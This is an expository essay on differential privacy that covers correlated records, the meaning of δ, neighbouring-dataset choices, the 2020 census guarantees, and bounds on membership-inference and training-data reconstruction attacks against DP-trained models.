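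The adversary knew the other users' records and tried to work out the missing one. He divided each city into 400 cells, set a prior based on the number of other users in each cell, and updated it by Bayes' rule. A better-informed adversary also knew who was friends with whom and gave extra weight to cells near the target's friends.

Liu and colleagues measured the leak as the average fall in the adversary's uncertainty, starting from 8.38 bits. They proved that ε limits this fall for an adversary who treats records as independent, but found that the fall exceeded the limit for the adversary who used friendships. He learned more with only 3,500 of the other users' records than the adversary who assumed independence did with all 6,968. They concluded that he had violated the guarantee of differential privacy.

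That conclusion does not follow from the measurement, because the starting figure of 8.38 bits is the uncertainty of someone who has ignored the friendships. The fall therefore includes whatever the friendships reveal without any release. In a comment under *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, the blog post that announced the work, Liu confirmed that the measured leak is above zero even at ε = 0, when the release carries no information. The experiment is thus better evidence that people's friends reveal their locations than that the noisy cluster centres do. An adversary with all the other records is also an informed adversary, so the usual limit of e^(±ε) still applies to him, whatever he has worked out from the friendships beforehand.

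Liu and colleagues proposed a stricter definition, *dependent differential privacy*. It treats two datasets as neighbours if they differ in one person's record and in the changes this causes in up to L − 1 dependent records. Adding L times the usual noise is enough to satisfy the definition, but usually too much. Suppose one value lies between 0 and 1, and another is half the first plus half an independent random number from the same range. Changing the first from 0 to 1 shifts their sum by 1.5, so noise meant to guarantee ε gives a weaker guarantee of 1.5ε. Multiplying the noise by L doubles it here, although 1.5 times the usual amount would be enough. Dependence can also help, since the same change shifts the difference between the two values by only 0.5.

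Liu and colleagues find the right amount of noise by calculating a dependence coefficient for each pair of records, from 0 for independent records to 1 for fully dependent ones. They concede that to calculate it exactly, the data holder must know how the data were generated. If the coefficient is too low, the protection is weaker. The method also covers only dependence between pairs of records.

### Data from a person and data about a person

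McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, objected in the comments to the claim that the guarantee requires independent records. He wrote that the original guarantee holds whether or not records are independent, and that Liu and colleagues were seeking a different, stronger one. He added that nobody could verify an assumption of independence.

McSherry drew a distinction between data *from* a person, which she hands over and could have withheld, and data *about* her, which includes anything others can infer. Differential privacy protects only data from her. He doubted that data about a person is always a matter of privacy, and cited the link between smoking and disease as an example.

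Mittal replied that removing his genome from a genetic database, for example, may not keep it secret if a close relative's remains there. McSherry agreed, but questioned whether anyone has the right to suppress a relative's contribution to protect himself. On this view, the genetic information that relatives share is not entirely one person's secret.

Mittal accepted the distinction and thought it supported his case. He argued that in social, communication and genetic data, withholding one's own record usually does not keep the secret. Engineers still apply differential privacy to such data without asking which secrets they mean to protect, he said, and users may not get the privacy they expect. His complaint is about how people use the definition, and is compatible with everything McSherry said about what it guarantees.

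### Conditioning on a record and changing it

Tschantz and colleagues attribute the disagreement to confusing correlation with causation. In their example, Ada and her son Byron consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect Byron's, so both answers contain information about Ada. This raises the question of whether differential privacy protects her only half as well.

Whether the promise assumes that records are independent depends on what happens to Byron's answer when Ada's changes. If we *condition* on Ada's answer, we compare surveys in which she reported the disease with surveys in which she did not. Byron is more likely to have the disease when Ada reports it, so his answer tends to change with hers. If we *intervene*, we edit Ada's entry in the database, and Byron's stays the same. Similarly, a programmer who is debugging can learn something about a variable's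 inputs by reading its value, but not by overwriting it.

Write D₁ for Ada's entry, "rest" for everyone else's, and do(D₁ = d) for an intervention that sets Ada's entry to d. The probabilities of output o are

Conditioning: Pr(o | D₁ = d) = Σ Pr(rest | D₁ = d) × Pr(M(d, rest) = o)

Intervening: Pr(o | do(D₁ = d)) = Σ Pr(rest) × Pr(M(d, rest) = o)

with both sums running over all possible values of the rest. Differential privacy limits how much the last factor can change with d. Under intervention, d appears nowhere else, so both sums are averages with the same weights and their ratio is at most e^ε. Under conditioning, the weights change with d as well, and differential privacy does not restrict them. They stay the same if the records are independent. If the adversary knows the rest, there is nothing left to average over.

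Tschantz and colleagues compared several definitions built in these two ways. Each requires the probability of every output to stay within a factor of e^ε when one record changes.

| How the record changes | Populations for which this must hold | Relation to ε-differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on all records | Every population | Equivalent |
| Conditioning on one record | Every population | Strictly stronger |
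| Conditioning on one record | Every population with independent records | Equivalent |
| Intervening on all records | Every population, or any single one | Equivalent |
| Intervening on one record | A single population | Strictly weaker |
| Intervening on one record | Every population | Equivalent |

The version in the last row needs no assumption about the records or the adversary, and it holds with the same ε. Tschantz and colleagues regard it as the best statement of what differential privacy means. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a PhD thesis, similarly introduces a causal definition to fix definitions that have problems with correlated data because they assume an adversary with partial knowledge.

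A single population is not enough in the fifth row because it may never contain the records that expose a leak. Suppose a dataset has two entries that can be 0, 1 or 2, but nobody in the actual population has a 2. A mechanism outputs 0 if both entries are 2, and otherwise outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. Changing one entry of a real dataset never produces two 2s, so the mechanism would look perfectly private in a test that used only realistic data. It still violates differential privacy for every ε, because an output of 1 is impossible with two 2s but has probability 1/2 if either entry changes.

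The causal account also distinguishes a person's condition from the record of it. Changing Ada's genes before Byron's birth could change both their entries, so the effect on the output could be as large as 2ε. Changing Byron's genes would affect only his own entry, because a son's genes do not cause his mother's. Likewise, if Alice brought the infection home to her nine relatives, her illness could change the probability of an output by a factor of e^10, but what she tells the health office can change it by a factor of at most e.

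### How much correlation adds

Even if differential privacy does not promise to limit what an adversary infers from correlated records, a data holder may want to know how much the adversary could infer. *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Ghosh and Kleinberg, 2016) defines *inferential privacy* with a parameter ν (nu). A mechanism has ν-inferential privacy for a person if seeing the output changes the odds between any two values of her record by a factor of at most e^ν. The parameter ν depends on the prior as well as the mechanism.

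An ε-differentially private mechanism gives ν = ε if records are independent, but guarantees only ν = 2ε if two people have identical records, and nε if n people do. For yes-or-no records whose correlations are positive in a strong sense, Ghosh and Kleinberg found an exact formula for the worst-case ν. If two people's records agree with probability 75% and are independent of everyone else's, the formula gives ν of about 1.47 at ε = 1. If they agree with probability 90%, it gives about 1.78. Adding ordinary Laplace noise to a count is enough to reach the worst case.

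Weak correlations do limited harm. Ghosh and Kleinberg fix everyone else's record and find the largest factor by which a change in one person's record could change the probabilities for another's. Half the logarithm of that factor is the first person's influence on the second. If the influences on each person sum to at most 1 − c, for some c above zero, then ν is at most 2ε/c. For example, if they sum to at most one half, a regulator who wants ν to be at most 1 can require ε = 0.25.

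As the total approaches 1, the ratio of ν to ε can grow without limit. A slightly stronger correlation can suddenly make ν very large, just as a small change of temperature can suddenly align all the atoms in a magnet, and the same mathematics describes both. A regulator who relies on this result must be confident that no adversary knows of correlations above the threshold, the sort of assumption McSherry thought nobody could check.

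Correlation also matters for membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a given record was in a model's training data. Experimenters usually draw members and non-members at random from the same source. They often score the attack by its *advantage*, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for an attack that is always right. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues proved in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (2020) that pure differential privacy limits the advantage in this set-up to at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), or 0.46 at ε = 1.

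Humphries and colleagues then drew the members and non-members from different sources. For example, one of a city's hospitals might supply all the training data, while the non-members are patients of the other hospitals. Without the model, an attacker who does not know which hospital supplied the data can only guess who is a member. If the model's behaviour reveals the hospital, he can classify every patient correctly by hospital. In the extreme case where all n training records are identical, differential privacy limits the likelihood ratio only to e^(nε), a bound that is useless for large n.

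To see how strong the effect could be, Humphries and colleagues sorted census records and criminal-justice records into two clusters each, trained models on one cluster and took non-members from the other. Standard attacks, which weren't designed to exploit the clusters, could then identify members perfectly even with differentially private training. Those clusters were artificial, but attacks also did better when the members came from a single health region or when the training data over-represented one gender.

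Humphries and colleagues say that this is not a flaw in differential privacy. Even a patient who refused to let her hospital use her record would look like a member, because the attacker has recognised the hospital rather than her record. An auditor therefore cannot use a high score in such an experiment as evidence about ε.

### What is left of the dispute

Much of the disagreement is about what "guarantee" means. The claim that differential privacy assumes independence is false if the guarantee is that one's own record makes little difference to the output, but true, or nearly so, if the guarantee is that nobody's beliefs about a person will change by more than a factor of e^ε. Independence is sufficient for the second guarantee but not necessary, since knowing all the other records is also sufficient. McSherry offered Liu and colleagues an alternative abstract, which said that differential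 privacy conceals the data supplied by each individual but not the data about each individual. It kept their attack and remedy and dropped only the claim that differential privacy assumes independence.

People disagree about whether they have a claim to privacy in what others' data reveals about them, and no theorem will settle that. McSherry calls such a claim "forgettability" and observes that honouring it in full would stop people from learning from data. He challenged his critics to explain why it should count as privacy, and Tschantz and colleagues knew of no explicit answer in 2019. But his own argument rests on a person's power to withhold her data, which is limited in a social network. If Alice and Charlie became friends because Bob joined, Bob can delete his account but not their friendship. His joining caused that friendship, so the causal reading of differential privacy does not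 resolve the case. Tschantz and colleagues suggest modelling what Bob's joining caused and limiting its whole effect on the release. A data holder who protects only Bob's own links has not done that, however small ε is.

Tschantz and colleagues discuss a neural network that predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. If its makers had trained it with differential privacy, no single participant's photographs would have affected it much, but anyone could still use it on a participant's picture. A person who thought the study too dangerous would therefore have to persuade the other participants to stay out as well, because her own refusal would barely change the network.

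## Where the promise weakens: δ, mistaken beliefs and the choice of neighbours

The proof that differential privacy protects against every prior holds only if ε caps the likelihood ratio at every output. Gaussian noise doesn't satisfy this condition, so DP-SGD and the mechanism behind the 2020 US census need a δ above zero. The proof also covers only the type of change that defines neighbouring datasets. Software for private training usually calculates ε for adding or removing a record, but many users want to hide something about people who are known to be in the data.

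### A mechanism that publishes one person's record

Suppose a hospital with 1,000 patients picks one at random and publishes that patient's name and full record. This satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/1,000. If two datasets differ only in Alice's record, the output can differ only when the hospital picks Alice, which happens with probability 1/1,000. The probability of any set of outputs therefore differs by at most 1/1,000 between the two datasets.

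Kasiviswanathan and Smith point out that this mechanism always reveals somebody's data. The δ of 1/1,000 limits each patient's risk, but not the chance that someone is exposed. The adversary learns the exposed patient's record with certainty, but would have learned nothing about it from the release if the hospital had replaced that record beforehand. Publishing a random sample has the same problem. Kifer and colleagues show that releasing m of n records unaltered gives each person an m/n chance of complete exposure, so a 1% sample satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01.

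A definition cannot drop ε and rely on a smaller additive allowance without losing either privacy or usefulness. Changing all n records one by one can change the probability of any set of outputs by at most n times the allowance. With an allowance of 1/(100n), that probability would differ by at most one percentage point even between two datasets with no record in common, so an analyst would learn almost nothing. A useful release needs an allowance of roughly 1/n, which is enough to permit publishing somebody's record. Limiting the likelihood ratio, as ε does, avoids this problem.

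The problem also does not show up in the error rates of an attack on a chosen person. An adversary who decides in advance to test for Alice's record can achieve a detection rate at most 1/1,000 above his false positive rate. Kasiviswanathan and Smith therefore find definitions based on such tests hard to interpret.

### How small δ has to be

Kasiviswanathan and Smith extended semantic privacy, which compares an adversary's posteriors with and without a person's record, to (ε, δ)-differentially private mechanisms. In their definition, a dataset D is drawn from the adversary's prior b, and an output t is then drawn from M(D). The mechanism M is *(ε′, δ′)-semantically private* if, for every prior b, with probability at least 1 − δ′, the two posteriors differ by at most ε′ for all n people at once.

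Their main theorem starts from an (ε, δ)-differentially private mechanism with

δ < (1 − e^(−ε))² / n

and concludes that it is (ε′, δ′)-semantically private with

ε′ = e^(3ε) − 1 + 2√(nδ) and δ′ = 4√(nδ).

For small ε, 1 − e^(−ε) is close to ε, so δ must be below about ε²/n. The proof sets aside the outputs at which the likelihood ratio may be too large:

1. Draw D from the prior and run the mechanism either on D or on D₋ᵢ, the dataset with person i's record replaced. The pair of dataset and output satisfies the (ε, δ) inequalities between these two cases.
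2. Set aside every output whose overall probability differs between the cases by more than a factor of e^(2ε). Together, these outputs have a probability of at most 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)).
3. For any other output, Bayes' rule divides the probability of the pair by the probability of the output. This adds 2ε to the original ε, so the posteriors agree to within a factor of e^(3ε) and an additive allowance. Kasiviswanathan and Smith choose an allowance of √(nδ). The outputs that need more have a total probability of at most 2δ/√(nδ).
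4. The condition on δ makes 1 − e^(−ε) larger than √(nδ). The outputs set aside for one person therefore have a probability of at most 4√(δ/n), and adding this up over n people gives 4√(nδ).

With 1,000 people and ε = 0.1, δ must be below about 9 in a million. Just below that limit, δ′ is 0.38, so the theorem allows the comparison to fail in 38% of releases. Reducing δ′ to 1% requires a δ of about 6 in a billion. Even then, ε′ is about 0.35, which allows the posteriors to differ by 35 percentage points, whereas pure differential privacy at ε = 0.1 limits the difference to 5. Once ε passes about 0.23, ε′ exceeds 1 and the theorem no longer limits the difference.

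Some of this weakness comes from the proof. A hospital with n records that publishes one at random with probability nδ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. With 1,000 records and a δ of 9 in a million, it exposes a patient in 0.9% of releases. That is far below 38%, but no proof could guarantee a general failure rate lower than 0.9% at these values.

The limits are much better for a single target and an informed adversary, who knows all the other records. Kazan and colleagues proved that, for any δ′ above δ, his odds change by a factor of at most e^(ε′) with probability at least 1 − δ′, where

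ε′ = ln[(δ′e^ε + δ) / (δ′ − δ)].

If the manager is 50% sure that a particular employee complained, and the noisy count has ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁷, he will, with 99% probability, end up between 48% and 52% sure. For a limit that fails at most once in a million releases, the formula gives a wider range of 43% to 57%.

An output completely exposes a record only if it is possible under one dataset and impossible under its neighbour. Kifer and colleagues note that δ limits the probability of such an output, but that most mechanisms in use cannot produce one. Gaussian noise, for example, can turn any count into any number, so no output rules out either dataset. But the likelihood ratio between the two datasets grows without limit far from the true count, and an adversary with mistaken beliefs may expect the true count to be very different from what it is.

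### An adversary who is badly wrong

Kasiviswanathan and Smith credit the following counterexample to Dwork and McSherry. Each of n people has a bit. The adversary is certain that everyone except Alice has a 0, and thinks Alice is equally likely to have a 0 or a 1. In fact, everyone has a 1. The mechanism publishes the sum of the bits with Gaussian noise.

Let n be 1,000 and the noise have a standard deviation of 10. This is fairly strong protection, since the mechanism satisfies the definition with ε = 0.5 and δ of about 7 in a billion. The published number will be close to 1,000. The adversary considers only two explanations, a true sum of 1 or a true sum of 0, and at an output of exactly 1,000 the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them is

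(1,000² − 999²) / (2 × 10²) = 1,999/200 ≈ 10.

His odds that Alice has a 1 rise by a factor of about 22,000, so he becomes 99.995% sure. If the mechanism had replaced Alice's bit with a 0, and he knew this, he could have learned nothing about her original bit from the output and would have stayed at 50%. The two posteriors are almost as far apart as they can be for someone who started at 50%.

Laplace noise with the same standard deviation gives pure differential privacy with ε of about 0.14. The table compares the two.

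| Published number | Standard deviations from 0 | Belief that Alice has a 1, Gaussian noise | Belief that Alice has a 1, Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| 30 | 3 | 57.3% | 53.5% |
| 100 | 10 | 73.0% | 53.5% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 99.995% | 53.5% |

Pure differential privacy avoids this failure because it caps the likelihood ratio at every output, including those the adversary thinks practically impossible. The (ε, δ) version allows the ratio to exceed the cap at outputs that are rare under the neighbouring datasets being compared. An output near 1,000 is extremely rare if the true sum is 0 or 1, but normal for the real data.

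For this reason, (ε′, δ′)-semantic privacy draws the dataset from the adversary's own prior, so δ′ is the failure rate he would expect if his beliefs were right. Kasiviswanathan and Smith also considered a stronger definition that must hold for every possible real dataset, and the counterexample shows that (ε, δ)-differential privacy does not guarantee it.

Kasiviswanathan and Smith do not count the adversary's certainty as a privacy violation, because the fault lies in his beliefs. Kifer and colleagues similarly call it a perceived breach and add that someone who sees such an unlikely output should question his prior. The arithmetic supports them, because Alice's actual bit has almost no effect on his conclusion. If she were the only person with a 0, the published number would be close to 999 and he would still be 99.995% sure that she had a 1. Alice may still suffer if he acts on that conclusion,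 and pure differential privacy would have kept him from becoming so sure.

### Hiding a record's contents

An adversary who knows that Alice is in the data may want to learn something else about her, such as her answer to a survey. Suppose the manager's survey publishes counts of the employees who feel supported and those who do not, each with Laplace noise at ε = 1. Adding or removing Alice changes only one of the counts, by 1, so the release satisfies ε = 1 for adding or removing one person. Changing her answer lowers one count by 1 and raises the other by 1, so the likelihood ratio can reach e². A manager who knows every other answer and starts out 50% sure of hers could become 88% sure, whereas he could reach at most 73% if ε = 1 also applied to changes in her answer.

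In general, converting a guarantee for adding or removing a record into one for replacing a record can double ε, and it also multiplies δ by 1 + e^ε. If δ is held fixed, ε can more than double. Suppose DP-SGD uses all the data at every step, with enough noise that its Gaussian parameter μ is 1 for adding or removing a record. At δ = 10⁻⁵, ε is then about 4.4. Replacing a record can reverse its gradient, which moves the sum of the gradients twice as far as removing the record would. That doubles μ to 2 and raises ε to about 10 at the same δ.

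Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, tested whether attackers could exploit this difference. They trained models on pairs of datasets, one containing a target and the other a canary (a record or gradient planted for the test) in its place. An attacker then guessed whether the target or the canary had been used in training, and they converted the attacker's error rates into a statistical lower bound on ε. All experiments used δ = 10⁻⁵.

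The first test used an artificial worst-case pair of records. The target's gradient always had the maximum length that clipping allows, the replacement's gradient pointed the opposite way, and all other records had gradients of zero. Across 25,000 runs of 500 steps each, repeated three times, the measured leakage exceeded the ε calculated for adding or removing a record and came close to the ε calculated for replacing one.

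For real data, Pradhan and colleagues designed four kinds of canary. One inserted opposite gradients directly into training. The others replaced the target with a specially constructed input, with the same input under a wrong label, or with a natural example chosen for its opposing gradient. They trained 2,500 models for each repeat of an experiment, half with the target and half with the canary.

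| Data and model | Planted gradients | Planted records |
|---|---|---|
| 500 CIFAR10 images, last layer of a pretrained image model | Above the add/remove ε | Above it when each step used a large share of the data |
| 5,000 film-review excerpts from SST-2, one layer on a pretrained text model | Above the add/remove ε | Above it in some cases |
| 50,000 Purchase100 shopping records, network trained from scratch | Above the add/remove ε | Not above it |

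The result for wrong labels matters most to someone who wants to hide an attribute, because only the label changes. Planted records worked less well late in training, when each step used a small share of the data, and with some choices of clipping length and learning rate. For Purchase100, the attacks with planted records therefore stayed within the ε for addition or removal. That ε is still not a valid bound for replacement, because the attacks with planted gradients exceeded it on the same data.

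The guarantee for a single addition or removal does not cover a replacement, so these results contradict no theorem, although Pradhan and colleagues describe them as violations of that guarantee. The mistake is to use an ε calculated for membership as a limit on what an attacker can learn about a member. Pradhan and colleagues warn that this mistake is easy to make because most software libraries, including the widely used Opacus, calculate ε for addition or removal. *Learning Privately from Graphs* (2026), which studies private training on networks of connected records, cites their work as its reason for using replacement instead.

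Differential privacy under replacement doesn't necessarily hide whether someone took part. A mechanism that publishes the exact number of records satisfies this definition with ε = 0, because replacing a record never changes the number. But an adversary who knows which other people took part can use the number to tell whether Alice did. If the number is already public, he may still wonder whether Alice or someone else supplied the last record. Sørensen and colleagues found no earlier bounds on how far such beliefs can move under replacement when δ is above zero. They derived some, along with an upper limit on how often these bounds fail for Gaussian noise.

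### The guarantees of the 2020 census

The Census Bureau added a whole-number version of Gaussian noise to millions of counts. It tracked the total privacy loss using *zero-concentrated differential privacy*, or zCDP, which has a parameter ρ (rho). For two neighbouring datasets, let L be the logarithm of the likelihood ratio of the first to the second, given an output the mechanism produces from the first. A mechanism satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for every pair of neighbours and every α > 1, the average of e^((α−1)L) is at most e^(α(α−1)ρ).

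The ρ values of separate releases add up. A single count with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ has ρ = 1/(2σ²). The redistricting data published in August 2021 had a total ρ of 2.63, the same as one count with noise of standard deviation 0.44.

To express this in terms of beliefs, Kifer and colleagues again compared the adversary's posteriors with and without Jessie's record, but replaced her record with a random one instead of a fixed one. They drew it from what he would believe about Jessie if he knew everyone else's records. Each output then has the same overall probability for him in both cases, so the denominators in Bayes' rule cancel. For pure differential privacy, this lowers the bound on the ratio of the posteriors from e^(2ε) to e^ε, for every prior and every output.

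Under zCDP the ratio has no absolute limit, but large values are rare if the adversary's prior is correct:

| Guarantee | Adversary | Probability that the ratio exceeds e^ε |
|---|---|---|
| Pure, with parameter ε | Anyone, however mistaken | 0 |
| ρ-zCDP | Knows all other records, correct prior for Jessie's | At most e^(−(ε+ρ)²/(4ρ)) |
| ρ-zCDP | Any correct prior | At most e^(−(ε−ρ)²/(4ρ)), for ε > ρ |

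The last row applies to the adversary's belief in Jessie's true record. In the example with 1,000 bits, ρ is 0.005, so an adversary with a correct prior would see a ratio above e^0.5, or about 1.6, at most about 5 times in a million. This guarantee doesn't cover the adversary who wrongly thought that nearly everyone had a 0. Kifer and colleagues also used the trade-off curve of f-DP to derive a limit for an adversary who knows all the other records.

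These limits are weak at ρ = 2.63, as Kifer and colleagues acknowledge, but stronger for particular facts about a person. For example, if Jessie's record moved to another census block in the same block group, the counts for her block group, county and state would stay the same. So an adversary who knows her block group and wants to find her block can learn only from the block-level counts, which have a combined ρ of about 0.11.

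The table shows how often an adversary could detect a change in these facts at a 5% false positive rate, according to calculations by Kifer and colleagues. The last column, based on their formula for any correct prior, gives a factor that the ratio of posteriors exceeds at most 5% of the time.

| What Jessie wants to hide | ρ | Detection rate | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her block, within a known block group | 0.11 | 12% | 3.6 |
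| Whether she is of voting age, and her block within the block group | 0.56 | 28% | 23 |
| Her race | 0.95 | 40% | 76 |
| Her race, and her block within a known tract | 1.32 | 49% | 200 |
| Everything in her record | 2.63 | 74% | 3,800 |

A factor of 76 restricts the adversary only if he would have given Jessie's true race a probability below about 1.3% without her record. The formula is also conservative, so the true factors may be smaller. The detection rates are more precise. They assume ordinary Gaussian noise, but Kifer and colleagues got nearly identical results when they simulated the Bureau's whole-number noise for the first and last rows.

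Jessie has to decide which row applies to her. If she thinks her block would give away her race, she should count the releases that reveal either her block or her race. The figures also leave out the state populations, which the Bureau published without noise. Kifer and colleagues left it to a later paper to study how those exact totals affect the guarantees.

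## How much an adversary can gain, depending on the prior

An output can multiply an adversary's odds by e^ε and still leave him almost certainly wrong, if his guess was very unlikely to be right to begin with. At ε = 10, someone who has narrowed a person's record down to two possibilities can become practically certain which is right, but someone trying to guess a random nine-digit number in the record still has almost no chance. Several research groups have used this difference to work out what protection remains when ε is too large to hide whether a person's record was used.

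### From odds to probabilities

Suppose an informed adversary guesses something about the target's record, such as its exact contents or a single answer, and let p be his prior probability that the guess is right. If ε applies to replacing a record, pure differential privacy lets his odds rise by a factor of at most e^ε, so his posterior probability q satisfies

q/(1 − q) ≤ e^ε × p/(1 − p),

and solving for q gives

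q ≤ e^ε p / (1 + (e^ε − 1)p).

The limit also holds for an adversary who knows less but believes that people's records are independent.

| Prior probability of the guess | Highest posterior at ε = 1 | Highest posterior at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 73.1% | 99.995% |
| 1/100 | 2.7% | 99.6% |
| 1 in a billion | 2.7 in a billion | 1 in 45,000 |

At ε = 10, differential privacy gives hardly more protection against a guess with a prior of 1/100 than against one with a prior of 1/2. When ε is large, the guarantee gives little protection once the prior reaches about e^(−ε), where the highest possible posterior is about one half. For ε = 10, that prior is about 1 in 22,000.

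### Ratio, gain and advantage

Differential privacy limits how much an adversary's odds can change, which also limits absolute changes in probability. Kazan and colleagues report that some critics still consider this the wrong kind of risk to limit, because people care about a small increase in the probability of disclosure if it is already high, but not about a large relative increase if it stays low. The prior at which an adversary learns most depends on how one measures the change. The table shows three measures at ε = 1.

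| Prior p | Highest posterior q | Ratio q/p | Gain q − p | Advantage (q − p)/(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 2.67 | 1.7 points | 0.02 |
| 10% | 23.2% | 2.32 | 13.2 points | 0.15 |
| 37.8% | 62.2% | 1.65 | 24.5 points | 0.39 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 1.46 | 23.1 points | 0.46 |
| 90% | 96.1% | 1.07 | 6.1 points | 0.61 |

The ratio is largest for long shots, where it approaches e^ε. The gain peaks in between. To find the peak, note that the highest posterior grows with p at a rate of e^ε/(1 + (e^ε − 1)p)². The gain stops growing when this rate falls to 1, which happens at

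p = 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)).

The highest posterior at that point is 1 − p, so the largest possible gain is

1 − 2p = (e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1) = tanh(ε/4).

At ε = 10, the peak is at a prior of only 0.7%, which can rise to 99.3%.

Advantage divides the gain by 1 − p, the most that anyone could have gained. It is 0 for an adversary who learns nothing and 1 for one who becomes certain. Putting the highest posterior into the formula gives

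advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1)p / (1 + (e^ε − 1)p),

which keeps rising with p, towards 1 − e^(−ε). An adversary who starts out 99% sure can gain only 0.6 points at ε = 1, but that removes 63% of his remaining doubt. At p = 1/2 the formula gives (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), the limit that Humphries and colleagues proved for membership inference.

Kazan and colleagues show how the choice of measure affects a practical assessment. A company serves 10% of the population and protects its user database with ε = 1.8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. An adversary who thinks it 50% likely that someone is a user has a 95% chance of ending up no more than 86% sure, which is a ratio of 1.7 and a gain of 36 points. If he starts from the population rate of 10%, he can reach 40%, a ratio of 4.0 and a gain of 30 points. An analyst would therefore worry more about the adversary who starts at 10% if he reports ratios, but not if he reports gains.

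### Reconstructing a record

Machine-learning researchers have mostly tested privacy with membership inference, but who is in the dataset isn't always sensitive. Anyone can see who belongs to a social network, for example, but the photographs its members share privately may be sensitive. In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) asked how much differential privacy it takes to stop someone from recovering such a photograph from a trained model.

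Their informed adversary also knows the training algorithm and the finished model, and has a prior for the target record. He produces a guess, and an error function measures how far it is from the truth. If no attack gets within a chosen error with probability above γ, whatever the other records are, the mechanism is *reconstruction robust* at that level. The baseline κ is the success probability of the best guess that ignores the output. Balle and colleagues proved that pure differential privacy gives

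γ ≤ κ × e^ε.

This is close to the exact limit from Bayes' rule when κ is tiny. But at κ = 1/2 and ε = 1, it gives 136%, and the exact limit is 73%.

They also built an attack in which the adversary trains thousands of models, each on the known records plus a different candidate image, and then trains another neural network to reconstruct the missing image from a model's parameters. The attack recovered recognisable handwritten digits and small photographs from models trained without differential privacy, but failed when the adversary did not know the model's random initial parameters. It also failed against digit models trained with differential privacy, even at large values of ε that barely reduced accuracy.

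A diffuse prior could explain that failure. Suppose the adversary treats a digit image as a list of 784 pixel values and knows only that it lies somewhere in a ball of radius 1. If success means coming within 1/2 of the true image, κ is 2^(−784), and his chance of success is below 10^(−190) even at ε = 100. But real adversaries know much more than this about pictures, and they may not want the whole picture. For example, an adversary may want only the four digits on the number plate of a photographed car. There are 10,000 possibilities, so at ε = 10 his probability of getting them right could reach 69%.

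At the other extreme, when the adversary already knows a lot, protection against reconstruction is equivalent to differential privacy. Balle and colleagues considered an adversary who has narrowed the target down to two records and thinks one is e^ε times as likely as the other. At ε = 1, the probabilities are 73.1% and 26.9%, so he is right 73.1% of the time if he always guesses the likelier record. If no output helps him do better, for any two records and any choice of the other records in the dataset, then the mechanism satisfies pure differential privacy with ε = 1. A guarantee against reconstruction is therefore weaker than differential privacy only because it leaves out these adversaries.

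Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024) caution in *ATTAXONOMY* that the success probability γ alone may be uninformative about privacy, because it depends heavily on the data and the error function. One has to compare γ with the baseline for the same prior.

The attack on private models may also have failed because it was weak. In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) let the adversary see the noisy gradients from every training step instead of just the finished model. Their improved attack began to recover digits at an ε between 100 and 1,000, and photographs between 1,000 and 10,000.

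The adversary then receives a shortlist of equally likely candidates, one of which is the target. A shortlist of two makes the task a form of membership inference, and a longer one makes it harder. At each step, the adversary subtracts the gradients of the records he knows from the noisy gradient, and measures how closely the direction of each candidate's gradient matches that of the remainder. He then checks which candidate has the highest total over all the steps.

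Hayes and colleagues also used DP-SGD's noise directly to calculate an upper limit on any attack's success. With a shortlist of ten photographs, their attack came very close to this limit at ε = 1, 10 and 100. The earlier bound by Balle and colleagues imposed no restriction at ε = 10 or 100.

They also found that the risk can differ between training runs with the same ε. They ran DP-SGD for 100 steps in several ways, always with ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The adversary had ten candidates to choose from, so a random guess would be right 10% of the time. When each step used about 1% of the data, no attack could succeed more than about 20% of the time, and their attack succeeded 15% of the time. When each step used nearly all the data, the limit was about 35% and their attack reached 32%.

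### One bound for three kinds of attack

The trade-off function explains why runs with the same ε can differ. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, showed that if a mechanism satisfies f-DP, an informed adversary's average success obeys

success ≤ 1 − f(baseline).

The same formula applies to an adversary who tries to reconstruct a record, infer a single attribute, or find a description that fits the target and nobody else in the data.

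If the mechanism ran without the target's record, its output would carry no information about that record, so the adversary would guess correctly with at most the baseline probability. A correct guess can therefore serve as a positive result in a test of whether the mechanism used the record. The test's false positive rate is at most the baseline, and its detection rate is the adversary's actual success rate, which f-DP limits to 1 − f(baseline). Because f is convex, this limit still holds after averaging over all the records the target might have.

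If an analyst knows only that ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the corresponding f gives a limit of 98% for a baseline of 10%. The full trade-off curves of the training runs by Hayes and colleagues give lower limits, from 20% to 35%, because a single pair of ε and δ is only one point on such a curve. Calculating the limit more exactly can also improve a model's accuracy. Kulynych and colleagues trained a language model to classify film reviews while limiting the gain from reconstruction to 15 percentage points, whatever the baseline. Their bound allowed about 20% less noise than the older one, and accuracy rose from 52% to 70%.

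The formula does not always give the tightest bound. For pure differential privacy with ε = 1 and two equally likely candidates, it bounds the adversary's chance of guessing correctly at 82%, while Bayes' rule gives a bound of 73% under replacement. Kulynych and colleagues derive a tighter bound for inferring a yes-or-no attribute.

Kulynych and colleagues' analysis of the 2020 US census shows how much the baseline matters. The state-level data had ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. A standard calculation from these two numbers gives an upper limit of more than 99 percentage points on an adversary's gain. The method of Balle and colleagues lowers this limit to 73 points and the new bound lowers it to 52, in each case at the worst possible baseline. For an adversary inferring whether someone has a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, Kulynych and colleagues report a gain below 0.001 points.

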